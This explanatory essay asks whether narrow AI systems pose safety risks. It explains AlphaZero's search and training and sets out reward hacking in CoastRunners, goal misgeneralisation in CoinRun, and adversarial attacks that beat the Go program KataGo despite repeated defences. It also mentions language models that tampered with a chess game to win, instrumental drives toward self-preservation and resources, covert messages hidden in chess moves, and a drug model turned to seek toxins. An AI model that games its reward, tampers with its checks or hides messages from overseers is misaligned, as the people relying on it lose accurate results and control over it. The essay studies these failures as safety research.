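# Whether narrow, single-purpose AI systems pose meaningful safety risks

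## What is a narrow AI system, and what would count as a meaningful risk?

A narrow AI system performs one task, or a small set of closely related tasks, and cannot competently do others. Examples include chess engines, spam filters, the programs that rank web search results, and many of the models that biologists use to predict or design proteins. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. For most of the field's history, developers built narrow systems because focusing on a single well-defined task made progress feasible. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, as perhaps the best example of this approach.

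People disagree about whether narrow AI systems pose safety risks worth much attention. A chess engine seems harmless, and Anthropic once used a chess program as its example of an AI with no risk of catastrophe. A model that designs biological sequences is also narrow, but it may not be harmless.

### What a system consists of

A model is the program that turns inputs into outputs. A system is one or more models plus whatever makes them usable, such as an interface, filters, a web connection or a robot arm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science, illustrates the difference with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that includes several models, a chat window, content processing and web access. The distinction matters for risk because the same model can be part of very different systems. For example, a chess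 model plays equally well whether its moves appear on a screen or are made by a heavy robot arm, but the arm could injure someone.

Most current models are neural networks, webs of simple processing units whose connections each carry a number called a weight. During training, the developer runs examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the next attempt is slightly better. The developer defines "better" with an objective, a quantity that training is meant to raise or lower. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had essentially one objective, its probability of winning. Anything the developer cares about but leaves out of the objective does not directly affect the weights.

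The output space is the set of all outputs a system can produce. For a chess engine, it is the legal moves, of which White has twenty at the start of a game. For a language model, it is any text, including working computer code. A small output space limits what a system can express, but the consequences depend on who or what acts on the output. A system that can only answer "yes" or "no" can still have serious consequences if its answer goes to a parole board.

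An agent is a system that chooses a series of actions in pursuit of a goal, with little or no human direction between them. Many writers now reserve the word for systems built on language models, but the older usage was much broader. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven definitions in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The earliest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, includes anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Under that definition, AlphaGo and self-driving cars are agents, and narrow agents have existed for decades.

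### Degrees of narrowness

The best-known attempt to place systems on a common map comes from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, wanted a way to measure progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. They separate two things that people tend to run together. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with humans who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. Crossing the two gives a grid:

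| Performance level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk (people do the work) |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from the early 1970s | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
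| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

The grid's general column is long out of date, but its narrow column has aged better. The bottom cell of the narrow column includes both Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists. They share a cell because the grid records how good a system is and how broad it is, but not what it is good at. The grid works for tracking progress, but it omits what one would most want to know when judging danger.

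Its other weakness is that it gives generality only two values. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, notes that Morris and colleagues grade how well a system performs across its tasks, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade how many tasks it masters and how varied they are. Their scale starts at G.0, for a system that can do nothing. A G.1 system masters a single task but can't transfer that skill even to closely related tasks, and a G.2 system masters a family of related tasks, such as board games. G.3 covers several different domains, G.4 most human cognitive domains, and G.5 all of them. AlphaGo is at G.1, a Waymo self-driving car at G.2, and ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3.

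Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also score efficacy, an agent's power to change its environment. The score combines how much the agent can alter with whether its environment is simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning that a person has to act on the output for it to have an effect. A system that only observes scores zero in every environment. One with a small repertoire of actions scores 1 in a simulation and 3 in the physical world, and one with near-total control of a physical environment scores the maximum of 5. AlphaGo gets a 1, ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 and the Waymo car a 4. These scores are rough and presented as heuristics, but the ordering is hard to dispute, since the car can injure people directly even though it is much narrower than the chatbot.

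The scheme fits less well when the output is a design. A model that proposes a molecule can act only through people, so it scores one point lower than a machine that has the same degree of control but acts directly, no matter how harmful the molecule is.

AlphaFold also shows that the definition of "narrow" is unsettled. Morris and colleagues call it narrow because it does a single thing. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) counts its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because the report's definition includes models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks within one domain, such as structural biology. The two sources disagree partly because they consider different versions of the software, and partly over whether adaptability makes a system general-purpose. Bengio and colleagues think it does, and point out that models trained to predict protein structure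 can also help predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind and design certain peptides. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI, likewise defines general-purpose AI by its adaptability to tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, but allows a narrow system to perform a whole "family of tasks". In everyday usage, a model that performs several protein-related tasks and nothing else is narrow. Anyone who reads that narrow AI is safe should check which definition the writer is using before applying the claim to biology.

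A product that does only one task may still run on a general-purpose model. Stockfish's developers trained it only to play chess, and it has no other abilities. A shop's customer-service bot built on another company's language model may answer only questions about deliveries, but the underlying model keeps whatever it learned about chemistry or code. The bot's limits come from the instructions and filters around that model. Bengio's 2025 report still counts a general-purpose model as general-purpose after someone adapts it to a narrower job, and counts any system based on it the same way. Morris and colleagues are looser, and list language models under "narrow" when the only tasks considered are things like short essays and simple code. The stricter rule is better for safety purposes because users may be able to get around the bot's restrictions and have it write malware, which Stockfish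 cannot do.

### Four routes to harm

Someone can deliberately use the system to do damage. This kind of misuse usually requires a dual-use ability, meaning one that is useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. Knowing how molecules bind to proteins helps drug designers and could also help a poisoner. Skill at chess helps chess players and can also help people cheat at the game.

A narrow AI system can hurt people by failing at its job, even if no one intends harm. Bengio's 2025 report lists biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful treatment recommendations among the harms of narrow AI. *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, a computer scientist's opinion piece published in Communications of the ACM after AlphaGo's first big victories, attributes much of the problem to users who overestimate the intelligence of narrow systems. People assume that a machine that beats everyone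 at Go must be clever in other ways, and by the same reasoning they may trust a diagnostic program with a disease outside its range.

An agent can also cause harm by autonomous action while working exactly as built. For example, a trading program whose only objective is profit might learn to make money by placing and cancelling orders to push prices around, even though no user intended this and no component failed. The extreme version is loss of control, where an AI system operates outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Discussions of that scenario usually concern general-purpose systems, and Morris and colleagues likewise pair full autonomy with highly capable general AI. But they classify a car that could drive itself anywhere as narrow, so their scheme allows for a fully autonomous narrow system.

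Structural risk arises from how a technology changes the situation of many actors, without any one misuse or malfunction. If every trading firm buys faster algorithms because its rivals have them, each firm is acting sensibly, but the market as a whole may become more fragile. Bengio and colleagues call a very similar category of risk "systemic risks", and warn that the EU's AI Act uses that phrase for something else. Structural risk can be meaningful within a single sector, even if Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are right that highly specialised agents are unlikely to produce systemic effects across several. The ACM piece cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when fast, competing trading programs showed how exposed the financial system was.

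Both international reports instead use three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They place loss of control under malfunctions. For narrow systems, it helps to treat autonomous action separately from malfunctions, because car crashes and bad medical advice are familiar harms, while a narrow agent escaping human control is mostly conjecture. Morris and colleagues suggest that at every level of narrow AI, the risks probably stem more from human actions than from the AI. They offer little argument for this, and they count accidental misuse as a human action, which makes the claim rather easy to satisfy.

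### How much harm counts

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Whether a risk is meaningful therefore depends on the threshold one chooses. Three thresholds cover most of the debate: harm to individuals, harm to large groups, and catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

If harm to individuals counts, narrow systems plainly pose a meaningful risk, because a self-driving car that misreads a junction can kill a cyclist. They probably do too if the threshold is harm to large groups. When thousands of cars run the same software, a flaw in how it recognises wheelchair users, for example, endangers them in every city at once, and the damage depends on how quickly the operator notices. An accidental catastrophe looks very unlikely, because the flaw would have to kill thousands of people before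 anybody grounded the fleet. Crashes are public, and an operator can take its cars off the road within hours. This judgement does not cover a deliberate attack on the whole fleet, which would be misuse.

Public arguments about narrow AI often skip this step. The ACM piece concludes that errors by "dumb machines" threaten individual humans "but not … humanity", except when a machine has the autonomy to unleash weapons of mass destruction. Its example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile shield proposed by the US in 1983 that would have had to fire within seconds, too fast for a human to decide. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* seems to say the opposite. It argues that narrow expertise in a dangerous domain such as biology is enough for disaster, although it says loss of control does depend on AGI.

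The two pieces hardly contradict each other. The ACM piece is about malfunction and counts a risk as meaningful only if it threatens the survival of the species. The Transformer piece is mostly about misuse, and the disasters it describes could be enormous while falling far short of extinction. It also conflates narrow systems with narrow capabilities. One of its examples is the sycophancy of GPT-4o, which is a general-purpose model. A language model with one alarming capability is a real worry, but it tells us little about systems built for a single purpose. The specialised biological model is the relevant example for those systems.

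### What the international reports leave out

The two *International AI Safety Reports* are among the broadest surveys of evidence on AI risk, and both are about general-purpose AI. Bengio's 2025 report focuses on it because progress there had been fastest and researchers understood the risks less well. The report does not address the risks of narrow AI, but it says that narrow AI "can also be highly relevant from a risk and safety perspective". It also leaves military uses, including lethal autonomous weapons, to other forums. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, narrows the focus to "emerging risks" at the frontier of capability, so it drops topics such as bias and privacy that the first edition covered. Its glossary defines narrow AI for contrast and gives chess as one of the examples.

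So these reports cover narrow systems only briefly because they focus on a different subject, and the brief coverage is not a finding that narrow systems are safe. The boundary is also odd, because Bengio and colleagues class AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2, another biological model, as general-purpose. This puts some of the specialised tools that worry people most in scope, but not a purpose-built hiring filter.

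## Why is a chess engine thought incapable of causing a catastrophe?

A chess engine is usually thought incapable of causing a catastrophe because it can only play chess. That is correct, but it depends on several separate facts, and some other narrow systems share only a few of them. AlphaZero, the program DeepMind used to beat Stockfish in 2017, is a good example because it learned chess with very little human knowledge of the game, and DeepMind described it in enough detail to show all of the network's inputs and outputs.

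### How AlphaZero chooses a move

The only input to AlphaZero's neural network is the state and recent history of a chess game, encoded as a stack of 8-by-8 grids with one cell for each square. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) lists 119 of these grids. Fourteen describe the current position, of which twelve show where the pieces stand, one for each of the six types of piece on each side, and two record repeated positions. The network gets the same 14 grids for each of the seven previous positions, which makes 112. The last seven give the side to move, the number of moves played, the castling rights and the number of moves without progress, which is needed for the fifty-move draw rule.

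The network turns this into two outputs. The first is a probability for every move it can represent. Each move combines a starting square with one of 73 ways to move the piece: 56 cover straight and diagonal moves, 8 cover knight moves, and 9 cover promoting a pawn to something other than a queen. With 64 squares, that makes 4,672 moves. Most are illegal in any given position, so the program sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the rest. The second output is the value, a number between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win.

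AlphaZero plays better when it looks ahead than when it simply plays the most probable move. It looks ahead by building a tree of possible continuations from the current position, one simulation at a time. Each simulation follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the program passes the value back up to every move on the path. *AlphaViT* (2024), which adapts the design to boards of different sizes, lists the four numbers that the program stores for each move: the number of simulations that have tried it, the sum and average of the values they found, and the probability that the network gave it.

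On the way down, the program always follows the move with the highest score. *Chess AI* (2021) gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + C \cdot P(a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Q(a) is the average value found so far for move a, P(a) is the network's probability for it, N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total for all moves from that position. When it is the opponent's turn in the tree, the program looks for the move that is best for the opponent. Q(a) draws the search towards moves that have turned out well. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has neglected, and it shrinks every time the search tries the move again. C sets the size of the bonus and grows slowly as the search goes on:

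$$C = 1.25 + \log\frac{1 + N + 19652}{19652}$$

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) used these two constants for MuZero, a later DeepMind program with the same kind of search.

Suppose that AlphaZero has run 100 simulations from a position with three legal moves. With these invented numbers, C is about 1.255:

| Move | Network's probability P | Simulations so far | Average value Q | Bonus | Score |
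|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook move | 0.60 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.106 | 0.206 |
| Pawn move | 0.30 | 25 | 0.02 | 0.145 | 0.165 |
| Knight sacrifice | 0.10 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.209 | 0.269 |

The bonus for the sacrifice is 1.255 × 0.10 × 10 ÷ 6, or 0.209. This gives it the highest score, so simulation 101 explores the sacrifice even though the network gives it a low probability. If the simulation reaches a new position with a value of −0.40 for the player who made the sacrifice, the average for the sacrifice drops from 0.06 to (5 × 0.06 − 0.40) ÷ 6, or about −0.02, and the extra visit cuts its bonus to 0.18. Its score is then about 0.16, below the rook move's 0.21, so the next simulation goes back to the rook move. When the simulations run out, AlphaZero plays the move they tried most often.

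This selective search makes up for AlphaZero's lower speed. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, yet AlphaZero won 155 of their 1,000 games and lost 6, according to *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of the work.

Training starts from random weights. AlphaZero plays both sides of each game, running 800 simulations per move and adding some random noise so that it tries a variety of openings and plans. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

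$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term (z − v)² penalises the network when its predicted value v differs from the game's actual result z. The middle term penalises move probabilities p that differ from π, the share of simulations that the search gave to each move. The last term discourages large weights θ. The search usually picks better moves than the network would alone, so training the network to imitate the search improves the network, which improves the next search. Silver and colleagues ran this loop for 44 million games of chess in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games.

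*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, credits AlphaZero with showing that a game program could be both general and strong, since the same design mastered chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Only the method is general, though, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can't play Go.

### The capability-limit argument

The capability-limit argument is that a system cannot cause a given harm because it lacks an ability the harm requires. For AlphaZero and catastrophe, it rests on four premises:

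1. AlphaZero affects the world only through its outputs.
2. Those outputs are moves in a game.
3. Its inputs say nothing about the world outside the game.
4. Its training rewarded only the results of games.

The first premise rules out hidden ways for the network to act. A small program reads the numbers the network outputs and converts them into a move in a fixed way. No code connects those numbers to an email account, a bank or the files that hold the network's weights, so no pattern of numbers can send a message, spend money or copy the network to another computer. An engineer can check this by reading the surrounding code, without understanding the network. The premise would be false for a chess player that could also run commands on its host computer. Some language models with that ability have cheated at chess by tampering with the game.

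The second premise rules out direct damage, since a legal chess move cannot by itself harm anything outside the game. It also severely limits communication. With about 30 legal moves to choose from, a single move can carry about 5 bits of information, so a 40-move game could carry about 200 bits, enough for a message of 25 characters. In principle, an engine could use these moves to threaten or bribe its opponent in code, but it would need to have a message to send and to know that it had an opponent who could read the code.

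None of the 119 grids that AlphaZero takes as input shows the date, the operator or the power switch, so its choice of move cannot depend on any of them. It can't, for instance, play differently when its developers are watching. Its weights contain no such information either, because it trained only on its own games. The rules of chess generate every position in its search tree, so the search never considers events outside the game, such as the opponent falling ill or the tournament hall losing power.

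The fourth premise is that training changes the weights only in ways that help the network predict results and imitate the search. This rules out most irrelevant skills, such as persuasion, which would help with neither task. But the premise is weaker than it looks, because it describes what training rewarded, and a network can learn something else that happened to earn the same reward.

A well-known worry about advanced AI might seem to apply even to a chess engine. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's review of arguments for catastrophic risk, *Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the Instrumental Convergence Thesis, which holds that some subgoals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, are useful for a wide variety of final goals. In the review's example, an AI whose only goal is to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for more computing power.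 A chess engine would also win more games if it had faster hardware, so the thesis might suggest that it should try to get some.

AlphaZero can't seek faster hardware because it lacks the abilities this requires. A system must be able to represent hardware and must have some output that helps to obtain it. The theorem-prover in the example has these abilities only if its designers built them in or if it acquired them through training on more than theorems. A program that reads axioms and prints proofs would be in much the same position as AlphaZero.

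Bales and colleagues also point out that the worry depends on a system being highly capable at tasks that are useful for gaining power, not on it having a single, unified general intelligence. Chess is not such a task, which supports the case for calling AlphaZero safe. But narrowness alone doesn't guarantee safety, because some narrow skills, such as making money and breaking into computers, are useful for gaining power.

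The argument is attractive because it still holds as chess engines improve. AlphaZero could become a thousand times better at chess without affecting any of the four premises. Many other reassurances about AI say only that current systems are not yet good enough to do harm, so they hold only until the systems improve.

### The same premises applied to other narrow systems

The premises mention a game, but they make sense for any closed task, meaning one in which the inputs, outputs and rewards have no connection to anything outside. Three other narrow systems fail this test in different ways:

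| System | Output | Premises that fail | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading program | Orders to buy and sell | 2, 3 and 4 | The orders move real prices, the inputs show how prices responded, and the reward is real profit |
| Drone's target recogniser | A label, such as "vehicle" | 2, and 3 in part | A weapon may fire because of the label, and the camera shows real places |
| Genome model | A DNA sequence | 2, and 3 in part | A laboratory can make the sequence, and the training data describe real organisms |

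The second premise fails for all three, so the argument about chess depends mostly on that premise. A small output space protects people no better here than it did with the parole board, because one of the recogniser's labels could get somebody killed.

Of the three, only the trading program has everything it needs to cause harm by its own actions. It acts on the market, observes the effect and earns a reward if the effect was profitable, so it could learn to manipulate prices. The recogniser and the genome model have no such feedback loop, so their danger depends on what other people or machines do with their output. When a premise of the chess engine argument fails for a system, that argument is no longer a reason to think the system is safe, but the system is not necessarily dangerous. Judging the danger requires evidence about markets, weapons or biology.

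The second premise can also become false without any change to the model, as when someone moves a recogniser from a photo archive to an armed drone. Bales and colleagues note that people might voluntarily hand power to AI systems because the systems are useful, and give the example of a military that puts AI in control of its drones. The argument therefore covers only a model doing what its developers set it up to do in a particular setting, not what somebody else could do with the model or the method that produced it.

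### High scores for the wrong behaviour

None of the four premises implies that a system does its task properly. Game-playing programs have failed in some strange ways. Researchers have been able to study these failures closely because games are simple and easy to repeat.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, with the game's score as its reward. Human players understand that the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and not directly for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared shortly after being hit, and it circled there indefinitely, timing each turn to hit them as they came back. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong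 way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. The agent optimised its reward correctly. DeepMind (2020) attributes the episode to reward shaping, which gives an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that the agent earns points when some measure of progress rises and loses them when it falls. Under that scheme, a boat that ends up where it started would gain nothing from the loop, whereas in CoastRunners it earned points on every circuit of the lagoon.

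Chess largely avoids this problem because the rules define winning completely. AlphaZero's designers wanted it to win, so they rewarded it for winning. The only artificial rule they had to add about results counted very long chess games as draws. Few useful tasks outside games are so easy to specify. A trading firm wants to profit without breaking the law or wrecking the market, but only the profit is easy to measure. OpenAI suggested several remedies, including learning from human demonstrations, and thought that even a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat out of the lagoon. That seems plausible, since anyone can see that something is wrong when a boat is going in circles on fire. A human reviewer would find it harder to spot a trading strategy that makes money by improper means.

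### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

An agent can also go wrong when the reward is exactly what its designers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers tested the trained agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

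Going right and getting the coin had always earned the same reward, so training gave the agent no way to distinguish the two. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one that training rewarded. Unlike the CoastRunners boat, the CoinRun agent scores badly on its own reward. Writing the reward more carefully would not have helped, because it was already correct.

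A further test showed how hard it can be to tell what an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues used a training method with two parts: an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. They found that the actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the end wall, which could suggest that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked straight through it all 114 times it got there, into an area the critic assigned a lower value.

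The same paper has examples from other games. An agent that learned to find cheese in the top-right corner of a maze kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. Another agent was trained to open chests in a game that had twice as many chests as keys, and it learned to collect keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to gather keys it had no use for.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the main experiment. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more than the 55.50% achieved by a crude program that randomly alternated between three ways of moving right. Most of the agent's successes apparently happened only because the coin was on its path. Armstrong and colleagues' own method generates two candidate explanations of the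 reward and asks a human to pick the right one. It raised the figure to 71.70%, though the agent also got extra practice on the new levels and still missed the coin in more than a quarter of them.

The small gap between the trained agent and the crude program is a reason for some caution about the word "goal". A habit of pressing the right-hand button, plus some skill at jumping, would explain most of what the CoinRun agent does. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test that separates goal-directed behaviour from habit, but they applied it to a much simpler grid world. The label may not matter much for safety, because an agent that competently goes to the wrong place can do more damage than one that gets stuck at the start, whatever explains its behaviour.

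When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an independent replication, found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to train agents that could find coins anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in the maze, where the agent kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region. All these fixes depend on knowing which two things training has confused. The confusion is easy to see with a coin and a wall, but with a target recogniser it might involve the lighting, the season or the camera angle, and the developers might not think to vary the one that matters.

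### Beating a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether a system far better than any human is also reliable. They used KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo works much like AlphaZero. It learned by playing itself, and it searches a tree of continuations using a network that outputs move probabilities and an estimate of the chance of winning.

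The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own side of the games. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose. The training required a copy of KataGo to practise on, but no access to the weights. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

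The adversary first beat KataGo by getting it to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still has enemy stones in it. The adversary left stray stones in KataGo's large territory and kept a small corner entirely for itself. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed in reply and won on points. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

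So they trained a new adversary against the patched version, and it found a much deeper flaw. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary coaxed KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of such a game, KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. More search helped KataGo, but not enough, even with the passing rule switched off again:

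| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, although a version that used 7.6% was nearly as effective against the patched program.

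The adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it easily. It beats KataGo only by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudges. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper learned to do the same by studying the adversary's games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time, without help from a computer. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone.

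Other Go programs share KataGo's flaw. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should never beat a superhuman program. Human players have since used the ring attack successfully against both programs and several others.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

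KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning and won none of 50 games against a new version that searched just 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo. Using a slightly different form of the same attack, it won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

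Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, went on to test three defences more systematically. One was the developer's own approach, which by then included many more example positions. Another was an arms race: for nine rounds, the researchers trained an adversary to beat the program and then trained the program to beat the adversary. The third changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches, and its developer had suggested that this might explain why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program on a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It was the first such program to reach professional level. New adversaries beat every defended program:

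| Defended program | Successful attack | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of arms race | Ring with many exposed stones | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of arms race | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
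| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, the adversary arranged the board so that KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not take one back because of a rule against repeating positions. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network received an input showing which moves the rule forbade. The other attacks were variations on the ring. Humans find them similar and about equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to stop one version often lost to the next.

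Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with its own strengths and habits, so it may never meet a strategy it handles badly and learn to handle it. They don't rule out a more general problem with deep learning.

The defences did make attacks harder. The 81% adversary won only 4% of games when the defended program searched 4,096 positions per move, and Wang and colleagues thought that with far more training of this kind, KataGo might take too much computing power to exploit. Blocking any one known attack is easy, but finding another is also fairly easy. The 81% adversary needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat, and the 42% adversary needed 26%.

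It is uncertain how far this extends beyond Go. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and they tested no other game. Their attack also required a copy of the target to practise on, which the owner of a trading program or a military recogniser would try to keep secret. But Tseng and colleagues had picked Go because it looked like an easy place to defend a program against attack. The program was vastly better than people, its opponents had a limited set of legal moves, and the ring attack was simple enough to explain to a beginner. Image classifiers and language models also fail badly on inputs designed to fool them, and the range of possible inputs is much wider. It would be surprising if narrow systems in messier domains were more robust.

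KataGo's losses do not weaken the capability-limit argument, because its mistakes are only bad moves in Go, which cannot cause a catastrophe by themselves. But the argument does not assume that KataGo is reliable, so it gives no reason to trust a similar system whose outputs do matter. People had used KataGo as a training partner and analysis tool since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness until they trained a program to look for one. Enemies would have a much stronger motive to look for weaknesses in a drone's target recogniser.

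## How easily can a system built for one task be turned to another?

Turning a narrow system to another task can take anywhere from no work to several years of work by a skilled team, depending on whether people reuse the finished system, its weights, its data, or only its training method. The argument that a chess engine can't cause a catastrophe depends on the engine continuing to play chess, so it matters how hard other narrow systems are to repurpose.

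### Five kinds of repurposing

Repurposing comes in at least five kinds, which differ mainly in how much someone has to add. The costs below are rough estimates.

| Kind | What carries over | What someone must supply | Rough cost | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same system, new user | Everything | A copy of the system, or access to it | Often nothing | Anyone who can run the software |
| Same weights, new objective or threshold | Everything the network has learned | A new setting, or a new way to score outputs | Hours of work | A programmer who can change the settings |
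| Further training | Most of what the network has learned | New examples, usually with labels | Minutes of computing in easy cases, months of labelling in hard ones | A programmer who has the weights |
| Same training method, new problem | The design, and perhaps some code | A simulator or other source of practice, a reward and a full training run | Thousands to millions of dollars | A skilled team |
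| Component of a larger system | The trained model | Sensors, machinery and rules for acting on the output | The cost of the larger system | Whoever builds the larger system |

A player who secretly consults a chess engine during a tournament is a new user of an unchanged system. Researchers at a drug-discovery company gave their model a new objective when they made it seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. The adversary that beat KataGo contained KataGo's own network as a component.

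Each kind of repurposing requires different safeguards. A developer who keeps the weights secret and offers the system only over the internet can refuse to let outsiders train it further, and can cut off customers who misuse it. A developer who publishes the weights can do neither. But keeping the weights secret does not stop people from applying the training method to another problem once the method is public.

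### AlphaZero's method after chess

AlphaZero's method needs little more than a description of the current position, a list of possible moves, a way to work out what each move leads to, and a final score. It reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours, even though Silver and colleagues thought the network design was arguably less suited to chess and shogi than to Go. Many problems outside games also have positions, moves and scores, or can be described in those terms with some ingenuity.

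One such problem is video compression. A video encoder gives each frame a number, the quantisation parameter, that controls how much detail to throw away. The file has a size limit, so data spent on one frame leaves less for the others. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mankowitz, Broshear and colleagues, 2022) treated each choice of parameter as a move in a game. MuZero differs from AlphaZero mainly in that it learns to predict the consequences of its moves instead of relying on exact rules. Compression has no opponent, so the program competed with its own past performance and scored a win when it did better. Its videos were on average 6.28% smaller than those from the encoder's usual method, at the same quality.

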